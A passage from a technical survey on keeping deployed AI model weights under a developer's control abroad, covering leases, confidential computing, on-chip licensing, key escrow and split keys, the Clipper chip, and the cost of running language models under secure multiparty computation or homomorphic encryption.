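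With a one-hour lease renewed every ten minutes, an operator who defied the developer could run the model for at most another hour. But an interruption of more than an hour in the cable, the broker or the developer's own systems would stop the model, and one failure in A could shut down every site abroad at once. A 30-day lease would outlast nearly any repair, but a hostile operator could then use the model for a month after the developer withdrew permission. The right length depends on whether the developer worries more about misuse of the model or about interrupting the work that relies on it.

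The key manager's location also matters. If it is in B and can grant renewals without contacting A, cutting the connection has no effect on the service. For the cutoff to stop the service, the developer would have to give the key manager its own lease, so that it could no longer issue keys unless A renewed the lease. Even then, a key manager in B could restart a crashed server during the outage until its lease expired, which one in A could not do.

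### Clocks and isolated networks

A lease also needs a clock that the operator cannot change. A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host or from a server on the network, and the operator controls both in B. He could make a 24-hour lease last 48 hours by running the clock at half speed, or keep it from ever expiring by setting the clock back each evening. The developer therefore needs a counter in the processor that the hypervisor cannot slow down or reset. Signed timestamps in the broker's renewals would expose a wrong clock while the connection works, but the lease matters most when the connection is down.

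If the broker is in A, a counter that starts at zero whenever the machine starts is enough, because the model cannot restart without a new key. A key manager on site needs stronger protection, because its record of how much of its own lease is left must survive a loss of power. Without that protection, an operator could restore the previous day's copy of the record and use the same day of the lease again.

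Some customers, such as defence ministries, keep their most sensitive systems on networks with no outside connection. No message from A can reach these networks, so A cannot revoke permission remotely. *Lease Cap*, a draft specification from the small developer Sirraya Labs, uses the term "zombie capability" for a permission that still works after being withdrawn in this way. It proposes permissions that lapse unless the holder keeps renewing them, but the renewals cannot reach an isolated network either.

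Key release can still work without a connection. NVIDIA tells operators of isolated sites to store the reference measurements for the GPU in advance, and the key manager can run on site. But a stored list of revoked certificates will not include certificates that NVIDIA revoked after the list was copied. The developer has to settle its policy before delivery, and someone has to carry any later changes to the site. For instance, a courier could bring a signed renewal of the permission to run the model every month in return for a new attestation report, which would let the developer in A decide each month whether the model keeps running. If the permission has no expiry date, the developer keeps some protection against copying but gives up the power to stop the model.

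### Which developers deliver weights this way

Google has gone furthest among the developers of the most capable models. Its Google Distributed Cloud puts its cloud software and now its Gemini models in a customer's own data centre. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and supported confidential computing on both processors and GPUs. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced that the latest Gemini Flash models were available in preview, a trial stage before general release, on customers' own hardware, with Google managing the software over a network connection. Google already supported Gemini in the isolated version of the platform, which runs on Google-supplied hardware.

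The announcement quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, an IT company, who credits Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud with improving the company's manufacturing. The quote describes a deployment rather than a plan, so it is some evidence that the system is in use, but a testimonial in a vendor's announcement is weak evidence of how well it works. Sambi does not explain who holds the decryption key, whether it expires, or what happens to a running model if Google withdraws permission.

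The cloud company Cirrascale has an offer that is closer to the running example because it adds a third-party operator. In *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, LaPan (2026) announced in April that Gemini was available on premises as part of Cirrascale's inference platform. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), an unsigned repost of a news article, describes a Dell-built machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs and claims in its headline that the model vanishes when someone pulls the plug. This claim is plausible if the readable weights exist only in memory that loses its contents without power. Even so, the operator could keep an encrypted copy, and the developer would have no way to cut the power remotely.

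Several other offers date from the Dell Technologies World conference, where Dell presented its range of models for customers' own data centres:

| Developer | What the companies announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with confidential computing, according to NVIDIA | In preview |
| SpaceXAI | Grok models on premises, with confidential computing to protect the weights | Promised |
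| OpenAI | A link between Codex, its programming assistant, and Dell's data platform, according to DataCentreNews UK | Not evidence that weights leave OpenAI's control |
| Anthropic | Nothing, as ServeTheHome noted | No offer with Dell |

Reports conflict on OpenAI's role. ServeTheHome lists OpenAI among the developers that will offer their frontier models on premises. DataCentreNews UK's account is more specific and safer to rely on. It mentions only the Codex connection, which does not require OpenAI to hand over any weights. Dell also distributes models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6 for use on premises, but anyone can download their weights, so they need no key broker.

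Vendors sell confidential deployment of proprietary models, though most of these offerings are at an early stage. The underlying software is also new. NVIDIA notes that the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, cannot host AMD's or Intel's confidential virtual machines without additions. Ubuntu added support for AMD's in version 25.04 and for Intel's in version 25.10. NVIDIA's example validation used servers with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each with about 96 gigabytes of memory.

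### A lease on the chip itself

A licence could also apply to the chip. The GPU would run only while it held a valid licence, and would slow down or stop when the licence expired. This would affect every model on the chip, including one whose weights the operator had stolen or downloaded freely. Whoever issued the licences, probably the chip's manufacturer or a government, would hold this power, and the developer in A might have no say.

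*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three designs. The first, by Petrie, scatters small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks signed licences and keeps a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised calculation. When the allowance runs out, the block disables the circuits it guards. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no common protective shell.

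A second design, FlexHEG, puts the controls in one separate processor, which sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. A single processor is easier to shield, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. The cheapest option adapts the counters that an H100 already uses to measure its own activity and adds a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the counters and NVIDIA designed them for finding faults.

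A licence for a fixed number of operations needs neither a network nor a clock. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations would last 24 hours at full speed, or ten days at a tenth of that speed. The issuer could deliver the licence as a signed file, even to an isolated site. The licence would limit how much work the chip did, but would not guarantee that it stopped by a particular date. An operator who had saved up licences could keep running the chip until they were all used.

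None of this was ready in 2026. Ansari considers on-chip metering technically plausible but says it has no working prototypes, and ranks hardware enforcement among the least mature of the study's 20 mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. If work had begun in April 2026, when the study appeared, widespread use would have come between late 2031 and 2034. Chips already installed in B would not gain the new circuits.

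Chipmakers would have practical reasons to object. In the FlexHEG design, all of the chip's traffic passes through the extra processor, and nobody has published how this affects its speed. Customers abroad might also refuse to buy a machine that a foreign authority could disable. Ansari counts such sovereignty concerns among the main threats to controls on computing hardware.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not make it impossible. That may be enough for a treaty, whose members can respond to a broken seal. It would help the developer in A less. An inspection might show that the operator had disabled the licence check, but by then the chip would already be running without permission.

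## How escrow and split keys share the decision

In the arrangement described so far, the developer in A alone decides whether a machine in B gets the key. Its customers may object, because a bankruptcy or a change of policy in A could end a service that a hospital relies on. Other governments may worry that a developer with sole control of a very capable model could use it however it liked. Both groups might ask for key escrow, in which the developer deposits the key, or parts of it, with third parties who release it only under agreed conditions, but they would want very different conditions.

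### Continuity and restraint

Software companies have long deposited their source code with an independent escrow agent, who hands it to the customer if the supplier fails. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from one such agent, lists insolvency, the end of support and a material breach of contract as typical triggers for release, and advertises the same protection for AI model weights. According to Escode's *Release Conditions Management*, the process starts with a written notice, the supplier then has a set time to respond, and the contract specifies how to handle disputes. An agent can easily confirm a bankruptcy, but the parties may need a court or an arbitrator to decide whether a breach was serious enough to justify release.

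Customers also need to check what the deposit contains. *What is AI escrow*, from another agent, Codekeeper, lists model weights among the assets that an agreement may have to cover. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* offers customers the option of redeploying their deposited material "on the same model or a different one". Redeploying on a different model would preserve a hospital's prompts and workflows, but a hospital that needs the original model has to make sure that the deposit includes the weights or the key to them.

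Escrow for restraint is meant to stop anyone, including the developer, from using the weights without other people's consent.

| | Continuity | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the model available in B if the developer fails or withdraws | Keep any one party from using the model alone |
| Release conditions | Insolvency, end of support, serious breach, perhaps a political cut-off | Consent of a set number of holders to a stated use |
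| Who judges | The escrow agent, then an arbitrator or court | The holders themselves |
| If the developer does not respond | The agent releases the key after a notice period | The developer's silence counts as a refusal |

The last row shows the conflict most clearly. If the cable between A and B fails, a continuity agent will eventually release the key, but under restraint the holders must withhold it. An operator in B could cut the cable and then report that the developer had stopped answering, so the agent needs its own line to the developer.

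Ordinary triggers are also poorly suited to a cut-off caused by a government. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for customers worldwide. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) reported that the apparent reason was a US export-control directive limiting access to US nationals. It advised lawyers to reconsider clauses on export control, suspension and events beyond a supplier's control. Anthropic was not insolvent, and a supplier that obeys its own government may not be in breach. Customers who want protection from such an order need to name it as a trigger and choose an agent that government cannot command.

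Microsoft made a promise of this type in April 2025. According to The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans*, the company's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft would store back-up code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it if necessary. He did not specify which code. European law may increase demand for such promises. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), one level of the proposed act would require foreign-controlled cloud providers to ensure continuity and avoid exposure to other countries' sanctions and trade controls. Escrow inside the EU might help them comply.

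Source-code escrow ends with the customer holding the code. If an escrow agent did the same with weights, the operator in B could keep copying them indefinitely, even if the developer recovered a week later. The agent could instead take over the developer's key broker and release the key only to enclaves running the approved software. The hospital would keep its service, and the operator would still have no readable copy of the weights. But the agent would need enough technical staff to approve software updates.

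### Dividing a key with a straight line

Anyone who holds a whole key can misuse or lose it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret among n holders so that any k of them can recover it. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), a paper on dividing goods fairly without revealing people's preferences, states that k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Suppose the key is the number 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All calculations are modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The developer picks a random slope, in this case 5, and uses the line

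f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The holders get the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Holders 1 and 3 can now find the secret. The line changes by 9 − 16 = −7 between their points, which is 10 modulo 17. Their points are two steps apart, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Going back one step from holder 1's value of 16 gives the secret, the line's value at zero, which is 16 − 5 = 11.

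Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 16 at x = 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits that point with a different slope: a secret of 0 gives a slope of 16, a secret of 1 gives a slope of 15, and so on. Because the developer chose the slope at random, each secret is equally likely, and no amount of computing power will help. A scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. In general, k-of-n sharing uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. A real 256-bit key would need a prime number of at least 256 bits instead of 17.

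### Using a key without assembling it

The threshold protects only the first use of the key. Whoever combines the two shares learns that the key is 11 and needs nobody's consent to use it again.

Threshold decryption avoids this by letting each holder do part of the decryption with its own share. Suppose 11 is a private key, and the developer has encrypted the model's key with the matching public key. In ElGamal, a type of public-key encryption, the encrypted message includes a number that the recipient raises to the power of the private key to get the value that removes the encryption. If that number is 8 and the calculation is modulo 103, a person who knew the private key would compute 8¹¹ and get 23.

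Holder 1 instead computes 8¹⁶, which leaves 13, and holder 3 computes 8⁹, which leaves 76. They send only these partial results, and anyone can combine them:

13¹⁰ × 76⁸ = 23 (mod 103)

The exponents 10 and 8 are public and depend only on which holders take part. If the holders applied them directly to the shares, they would get 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17. The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so the same combination works in the exponent, and nobody has to calculate the 11. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could feasibly recover a share from a partial result.

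It also matters who chose the 11. A developer who creates the private key and hands out shares may keep a copy. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates such a scheme with three sites that fit a statistical model to cancer patients' data. Every site contributes to the public key and keeps its own secret share. Recovering each total takes a partial decryption from all three sites, so the scheme stops if any one is absent. The fitted values differed from those of an unencrypted calculation by at most 1.73 × 10⁻¹².

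Threshold decryption protects the private key but not the result of the decryption. The 23 in the example unlocks the model's key, which unlocks the weights. If an ordinary server in B combines the partial results, its operator can save the readable weights the first time the holders approve their use. Decrypting the weights directly, without a separate model key, would give the same outcome.

The holders therefore have to send their partial results to an enclave. Each holder should check the enclave's attestation itself and encrypt its partial result so that only this enclave can read it. A holder that relies on somebody else's check in effect gives that person its vote. If the holders also want to be able to stop a running model, the enclave needs a lease that expires unless k of them renew it.

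### The Clipper chip

The US government built a split-key escrow system for Clipper, a telephone encryption chip it announced in April 1993. The chip would keep out eavesdroppers but not investigators with legal authority. Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid described the system in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Smid managed the programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key. When the government's contractors programmed the chip, they split this key into two components, each of which looked random on its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept one, and a division of the Treasury kept the other. This was a 2-of-2 scheme, so either agency could refuse a release, and losing either component would make the key unrecoverable.

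Investigators also needed to know which chip's key to request. At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law-enforcement access field. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit key for that call encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting changes. The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, which all the chips shared. Investigators who intercepted a call decrypted this outer layer, read the serial number and presented it to the two escrow agencies with proof of their legal authority. Officers from both agencies then brought their key components on disks, and a special decryption machine combined them into the chip's key.

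The rebuilt key could decrypt everything the chip encrypted, including calls outside the period of the wiretap order. An investigator had to erase the key by the end of that period and send confirmation to the escrow agents. Denning and Smid also describe audit records and a planned version that would delete the key automatically. But in the first version, once the agents had handed over their key components, they had to rely on the recipients to follow the rules.

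The best-known flaw was in how the receiving chip checked the access field, and it did not involve the agents. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports tests of a prototype card with a related chip that used the same access field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or key, so it could verify only the checksum. A random block had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing. A sender could try random blocks on his own chip until one passed, then use it to communicate normally with other users. Investigators who decrypted the block would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

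Denning and Smid estimated that the search would take 42 minutes, while a draft of Blaze's paper gave 28. Either was too long for starting a phone call but short enough for email. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the attack did not expose anyone's conversations, and said the designers had accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. Blaze agreed that the encryption was intact. He had found that people could keep using this strong encryption while making the escrow useless.

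Only AT&T, Blaze's employer, produced a full product based on the system, and the government had given up on it by the end of the decade. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thought his earlier paper might have hastened the end but that key escrow would have failed anyway. The growing database of keys was an attractive target, and Clipper required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

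### Which objections apply to model weights

*Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015) argued against guaranteed access to encrypted data after American and British officials called for it again. Fifteen security experts wrote the column, and many of them had opposed Clipper. Some of their objections apply fully to escrowed weights, but others depend on features of private communication.

Neumann et al. warned that mandated access would reverse forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key right after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages. Weights are different because the operator has to decrypt the same file at every restart, so somebody must keep a key anyway. Their objection that mandated access adds complexity is also weaker here. They were considering hundreds of thousands of developers adding access features to their products, often for secret use, which would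 make testing difficult. An escrow for one model might involve a dozen sites and a few key holders, who can openly rehearse a release.

Their warning that stored keys create a concentrated target applies fully to the key for an expensive model. Engineers would normally protect such a key by splitting it or storing it offline. Neumann et al. argued that the police could not do this because they wanted rapid access. Clipper's designers, for example, aimed for decryption within two hours. An agent responding to a bankruptcy can spend days collecting shares from a vault. But if the holders also have to approve every restart after a crash, they need to act quickly and may be tempted to keep the shares online.

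Jurisdiction is also unresolved. Neumann et al. asked which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part in international access, and how anyone would decide. The developer in A and a ministry in B face the same questions when they choose an escrow agent.

Clipper was hard to sell because users gained nothing from the escrow and could buy something else. Escrow for continuity is easier to sell because the customer in B wants it. The cost of hardware also matters less, because recent data-centre GPUs already have enclaves. The counterpart to Blaze's trick is a developer depositing the wrong key or last year's weights, which the customer might discover only after the developer had gone bankrupt. To prevent this, the agent could regularly open the deposit inside an enclave and compare a hash of the contents with one of the weights in service. A 256-bit hash would make a search like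 Blaze's infeasible. Escode also recommends testing deposits of ordinary software, from which the customer has to rebuild the application.

Escrow is even easier to bypass when it is meant to restrain the developer. A developer that has kept another readable copy of the weights can use that copy, and the key holders may never find out.

### Proposals for shared custody

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for dividing a model among states. The note defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically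 feasible, each would hold part of what is needed to decrypt the weights, and two-thirds of them (six of the nine) would have to cooperate to do so. The main purpose is to prevent the US, which would host half of the computing power, from taking over the data centres after the project had built AGI.

Under this rule the US and its four English-speaking partners would be one country short of the six needed, so the other four founders could block them by acting together. The project's voting rules, however, give the US a veto that equal key shares do not. Releasing or deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, and the US would have 52% of the votes, so the others could not approve either without it. But with nine equal shares, any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the US. A two-stage split could give the US a veto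 over decryption too, by requiring a separate American component plus shares from any five of the other eight.

Forethought also wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries can use. If each leader could act alone, any one country could stop the model, even though starting it would take six. The US might disable the switches in its own buildings, and the partners would then have to rely on enclaves and leases.

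Nine governments could share the key to one copy of a model's weights while a second copy lay unencrypted on a developer's server. Other work on international agreements addresses this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights at a few physical sites from training onwards, with insider security that another party can verify. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes hardware-enforced custody as a possible basis for commitments about who may deploy and use a model.

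A company could also divide a key among its own officers, for instance so that three of five had to approve any export of weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that training a large model leaves many people with access to its weights, and recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only while they need it. Splitting the key would extend this principle, because no officer would have access alone. A split key would do little against a court order, since all five officers work for the same company and are probably subject to the same law.

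### Collusion, coercion and deadlock

The choice of k and n determines how many holders an attacker must capture and how many can prevent a release.

| Scheme | Captured holders needed to decrypt (k) | Holders needed to block (n − k + 1) | Lost shares it can survive (n − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 (Clipper) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6-of-9 (Forethought) | 6 | 4 | 3 |

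Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 2.8% chance of getting the key under 2-of-3 and about a 0.9% chance under 3-of-5. The chances of a blocked release are the same if each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time.

The main weakness of split keys is that the holders may not be independent of one another. If two of three holders are companies in country A, one order from A's government could compel both, and the scheme would be no safer than a single key. Clipper's two escrow agents were different agencies, but both belonged to the same executive branch. When the parties choose holders, they need to consider who could pressure each one. Spreading the holders over several countries helps more than adding another in the same country.

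Collusion is hard to detect because two holders in a 2-of-3 scheme can meet privately and combine their shares without leaving a trace that the third could find. The parties can reduce this risk by locking each share in a hardware device that produces partial decryptions and records every use but never reveals the share.

An attacker can also collect shares over several years as staff leave and backups go missing. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) examines a similar attack on a model whose pieces are spread over many computers. An attacker with only a few machines keeps leaving and rejoining under new names until it has seen every piece. The holders of a key can counter the slow collection of shares by refreshing them. In the example modulo 17, they would add the values of a random line through zero, such as 3x. The shares 16, 4 and 9 become 2, 10 and 1, and the secret is still 11. A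 thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one would get 15 instead. But the holders must destroy their old shares, because any two from the same round still give the secret.

Lost shares are easier to plan for. A 2-of-3 scheme still works if one escrow agent goes bankrupt or one vault burns, but after a second loss nobody can decrypt that copy again. The two remaining holders should therefore issue a new set of shares after the first loss, while they still can.

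Deadlock is a political problem, and changing the number of shares or the threshold only changes who can break it. Suppose the developer in country A, a ministry in country B and an agent in a third country each hold one share of a 2-of-3 key. The developer can no longer cut off B alone, but the ministry also cannot keep the model running alone. Whenever the two disagree, the agent decides. Adding two more neutral agents and requiring three of five shares would spread this responsibility, but the three agents could then release the key against the wishes of both A and B. If A and B instead each appointed two of the five holders, the fifth would have the casting vote.

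The effect of a stalemate also depends on what the holders are voting on. If they cannot agree to start a new model, nothing changes, but if they cannot agree to renew a lease, the hospital loses a service it already uses. An urgent security repair may need the same votes, so a group of holders who want the model stopped could stop it by refusing to approve the repair.

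## How a model can run while its weights stay encrypted

Once enough key holders agree, an enclave in B decrypts the weights, however the key is divided among them. The developer in A then relies on the chip to keep the operator out. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption avoid this reliance because the machines in B compute on the weights without decrypting them. Both methods are far slower than enclaves, which slow a GPU by a few per cent when the software is well adapted.

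### Splitting every weight between two servers

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. A simple version splits each weight into two random-looking shares and gives each to a different server. The servers calculate with their shares and never put the weight back together.

Suppose a weight is 7 and all calculations are modulo 101. The developer picks 60 at random as one share. The other must be 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves 7. As with a split key, one share alone reveals nothing. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each server multiplies its own share:

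- Server 1: 60 × 3 = 180, which leaves 79
- Server 2: 48 × 3 = 144, which leaves 43

The results add up to 122, which leaves 21, the same as 7 × 3. Addition also works share by share, so the servers can multiply a whole matrix of weights by a public input without exchanging messages.

Neither server may see the 21, however. Anyone who knows that the input was 3 could divide and recover the weight. The servers therefore keep the result in shares and pass it to the next layer of the network, where the weight and the input are now both secret. Multiplying two secret numbers requires communication. One method uses three extra numbers, a Beaver triple, which a helper prepares in advance and splits between the servers. Two of the numbers are random and the third is their product, for example 5, 9 and 45. To multiply a secret 7 by a secret 3, the servers reveal only the differences 7 − 5 = 2 and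 3 − 9 = −6, which look random to them. The product is then

45 + 2 × 9 + (−6) × 5 + 2 × (−6) = 21

and each server can work out its share of this sum from its shares of the triple. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, put the cost of a matrix multiplication at one exchange of messages.

The weights are safe only while nobody obtains both shares. If both servers were in the operator's building in B, he could add the shares together and recover the weights. The developer would therefore have to run one server itself or give it to someone the operator cannot influence, and the two servers would have to exchange data for every token. Whoever ran the outside server could stop the model at any time by withdrawing from the computation.

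### Activation functions and softmax

Networks also need steps other than simple multiplication and addition, because without them all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. One such step is the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negative values, so that 100 means −1. The shares 60 and 48 then mean −41 and 48. If each server applied ReLU to its own share, the results would be 0 and 48, which add up to 48 instead of 7. Neither server can tell from its share whether the secret number is positive, so they need a longer protocol with several rounds of messages.

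Softmax is harder still. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses it to decide how much attention each token pays to the others. It turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

Softmax takes exponentials and a division. *SecMoE* (2026) reports that a system called SHAFT computes softmax in a fixed number of rounds of communication, but SHAFT needs a trusted dealer to hand out matching random numbers beforehand. The developer in A could act as the dealer because it already knows the weights. But if it also ran one of the two servers, it could unmask the hospital's data.

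Another way is to replace the difficult function with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. For small x, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 is close to eˣ. At x = 0.1 the error is about 0.0002, but at x = 5 the polynomial gives 18.5 instead of 148.4, so the scores must stay in a narrow range. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrink the scores first and undo the shrinking afterwards. For scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these fractions and dividing each by the sum of the squares gives 0.881 and 0.119, which is the softmax of 2 and 0, so this step has the same effect as doubling the scores. Most layers of their model need two of these steps, and the last layer needs five.

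### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and it needs only one server. A toy scheme, with numbers much too small to be secure, shows the principle. The secret key is 10,007. To encrypt a number below 50, the key holder adds a random multiple of 50, the noise, and a random multiple of the key:

- 7 becomes 7 + 50 + 8 × 10,007 = 80,113
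- 3 becomes 3 + 100 + 5 × 10,007 = 50,138

The operator in B, who does not know the key, multiplies the two numbers and gets 4,016,705,594. The key holder divides this by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, 5,871. Dividing that by 50 leaves a remainder of 21.

The 5,871 is the product of the two noisy numbers, 57 and 103, so the noise has grown. Suppose the operator now multiplies the result by an encrypted 2 with a noise of 150. The answer should be 42. But 5,871 × 152 = 892,392 is larger than the key, so dividing it by the key leaves a remainder of 1,769, which the key holder decrypts as 19. Practical schemes hide numbers in long polynomials, but they too allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. A calculation's multiplicative depth is the number of successive multiplications it needs.

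Bootstrapping removes this limit. The key holder gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure on the encrypted number without seeing the key or the number. This produces a fresh encryption of the same number, which the server can then use in further multiplications.

Researchers who run neural networks this way mostly use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It handles approximate numbers and treats the noise as a rounding error in the last digits, which neural networks usually tolerate. One CKKS ciphertext (an encrypted block) holds thousands of numbers, and each operation acts on all of them at once. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings where a ciphertext holds 16,384 numbers and allows 13 multiplications in a row after each bootstrap.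 A bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. The paper's polynomial for GELU, a smooth activation function, has degree 47, so it uses at least six of the 13 multiplications.

### Whose secrets the encryption hides

In *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, 2014), a hospital wants a cloud service to predict which patients will be readmitted, without showing the service their records. The hospital encrypts the data and keeps the key, and the service runs its own model, whose weights it can read, on the encrypted data. Most later research has kept this arrangement. *FHEON* (2025) describes readable weights on the server as typical, and Fan and colleagues exclude the weights from what their system protects. If the operator in B ran such a system, he could copy the model even though he couldn't read the hospital's prompts.

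The term "model privacy" can mislead here. Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems they examined protect both the input and the model, but they define model privacy as hiding the server's weights from the user. That definition assumes that the server's owner also owns the model, whereas the developer in A needs the weights hidden from the server.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights as one of two common arrangements and states that the choice affects only speed. The effect on speed could be large. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) distinguishes multiplying encrypted data by a readable matrix, which the server can prepare in advance, from multiplying two encrypted matrices. With encrypted weights, nearly every multiplication by a weight involves two encrypted numbers. Leaving the user's prompt readable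 hardly helps, because the first layer's encrypted weights make its output encrypted, along with everything after it.

Encrypted weights also take up much more memory. With Fan and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext holds at most 32,768 numbers and occupies about 2 megabytes, even when it can support only one more multiplication. The weights alone of an 8-billion-weight model would grow from 16 gigabytes to nearly 480, about the combined memory of six H100s.

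Researchers have tried encrypting small parts of a model. *Felid* (2026) trains a language model with an encrypted adapter, a small set of additional weights. In *PRICE* (2026), a system for classifying images, an untrusted cloud stores only the encrypted final layer. A separate server runs the earlier layers, sends the cloud encrypted data, and decrypts each result with a key the cloud never has. This is close to what the developer in A wants. Encrypting the last layer also takes less computation than encrypting any other, because no later layer has to work on encrypted data. But if the operator in B had all the other layers in readable form, he could probably train a replacement for the encrypted one.

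### What the best systems cost

In all of the fastest recent results for language models, whoever runs the model can read the weights. The slowdown in these results is therefore roughly the least that the developer in A would face.

| Reported by | Model and hardware | Time | Data exchanged | What is hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | 366 s for one pass over a 128-token prompt | Prompt and result only | Prompt, from the server |
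| Fan and colleagues, for a system by Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for one pass over 4,096 tokens | Prompt and result only | Last 128 tokens, from the server |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one H100 | 544 s per generated token | Prompt and answer only | Prompt and answer, from the server |
| Das and colleagues, for NEXUS (2025) | 7 to 13 billion weights, four A100s | 52 s per token in batches of 32; about 28 minutes for a single query | Not given | Prompt, from the server |
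| Das and colleagues, for BumbleBee (2025) | 7 to 13 billion weights, ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | Prompt, from the server; weights, from the user |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems was directly comparable, because the systems in the other pairs differed in, for example, the model, the security assumptions or which overheads they counted.

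Running models under encryption has nonetheless become much faster. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for distributing protected models, dismissed homomorphic encryption because a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes per pass. Fan and colleagues ran a model 80 times as large in about six minutes. Their starting version, adapted from an earlier system, took 1,652 seconds (about 28 minutes) on the same GPU. They found that matrix multiplication took three-quarters of the time in a typical layer of that version, whereas Das and colleagues describe the non-linear steps as the main source of overhead in private inference. Much of the multiplication time was spent converting readable weights into a form that could be multiplied with ciphertexts, so Fan and colleagues rearranged the data to reuse each converted weight. *MOAI* (2026) also reports that matrix multiplication takes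 the most time. For each layer of Llama-3-8B, it gives 18 seconds of GPU time for multiplying by the feed-forward weights and about one second for each bootstrap.

Each pass over a prompt yields at most one new token. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole generation loop on the server, including the choice of each token, but they used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. The first token took 77 minutes and each further one took nine, so a 500-token answer would take more than three days. For Llama-3-8B, they project at least 26 minutes per token from the bootstraps alone. At the same speed per bootstrap, their bootstrap count for Llama-3-70B implies about an hour and a half per token.

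The polynomials reduce accuracy only slightly. When Fan and colleagues substituted them for the exact functions, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They ran this test without encryption on only 1,016 tokens, and they did not report perplexity for the encrypted model. Kanpak and Unat compared encrypted and ordinary runs of nanoGPT, a very small model, at 13 prompt lengths, and the tokens matched at 12 of them. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, the encrypted calculation can pick the wrong one.

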